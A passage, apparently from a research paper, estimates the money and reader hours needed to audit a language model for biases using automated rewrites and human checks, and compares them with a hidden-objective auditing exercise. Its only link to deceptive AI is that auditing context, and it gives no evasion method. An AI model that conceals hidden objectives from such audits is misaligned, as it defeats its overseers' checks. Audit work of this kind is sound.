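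The computing is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for 50,000 rewrites of film reviews, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. If three rewriters each made four versions of each of 2,500 responses (two for the double rewrite, a third to check whether side effects build up, and a control edit), the 30,000 rewrites would cost about $36 at the same price. Even if real answers were five times as long as a film review and each well-matched control edit took ten attempts, the total would be just under $600. Newer rewriters may cost more or less per word.

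The larger burden is people's time. A sample of 282 texts is enough to estimate a gap between two groups to within about 9 percentage points. If two readers each spend a minute on every text, they need a little over nine hours in total. That is reasonable for one finding, given that teams in the hidden-objective exercise spent tens of hours. Repeating it for 52 candidate biases would take almost 500 hours, which few auditors could spare.

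The obvious compromise is to require the rows that a script can fill in for every attribute tested, including those that showed no effect, and human readers only for the findings on which the audit's conclusion depends. For 52 attributes, the rewriting would cost about $30,000 under the higher-cost assumptions and about $2,000 under the lower-cost ones. The reading would take about 30 hours for three such findings.
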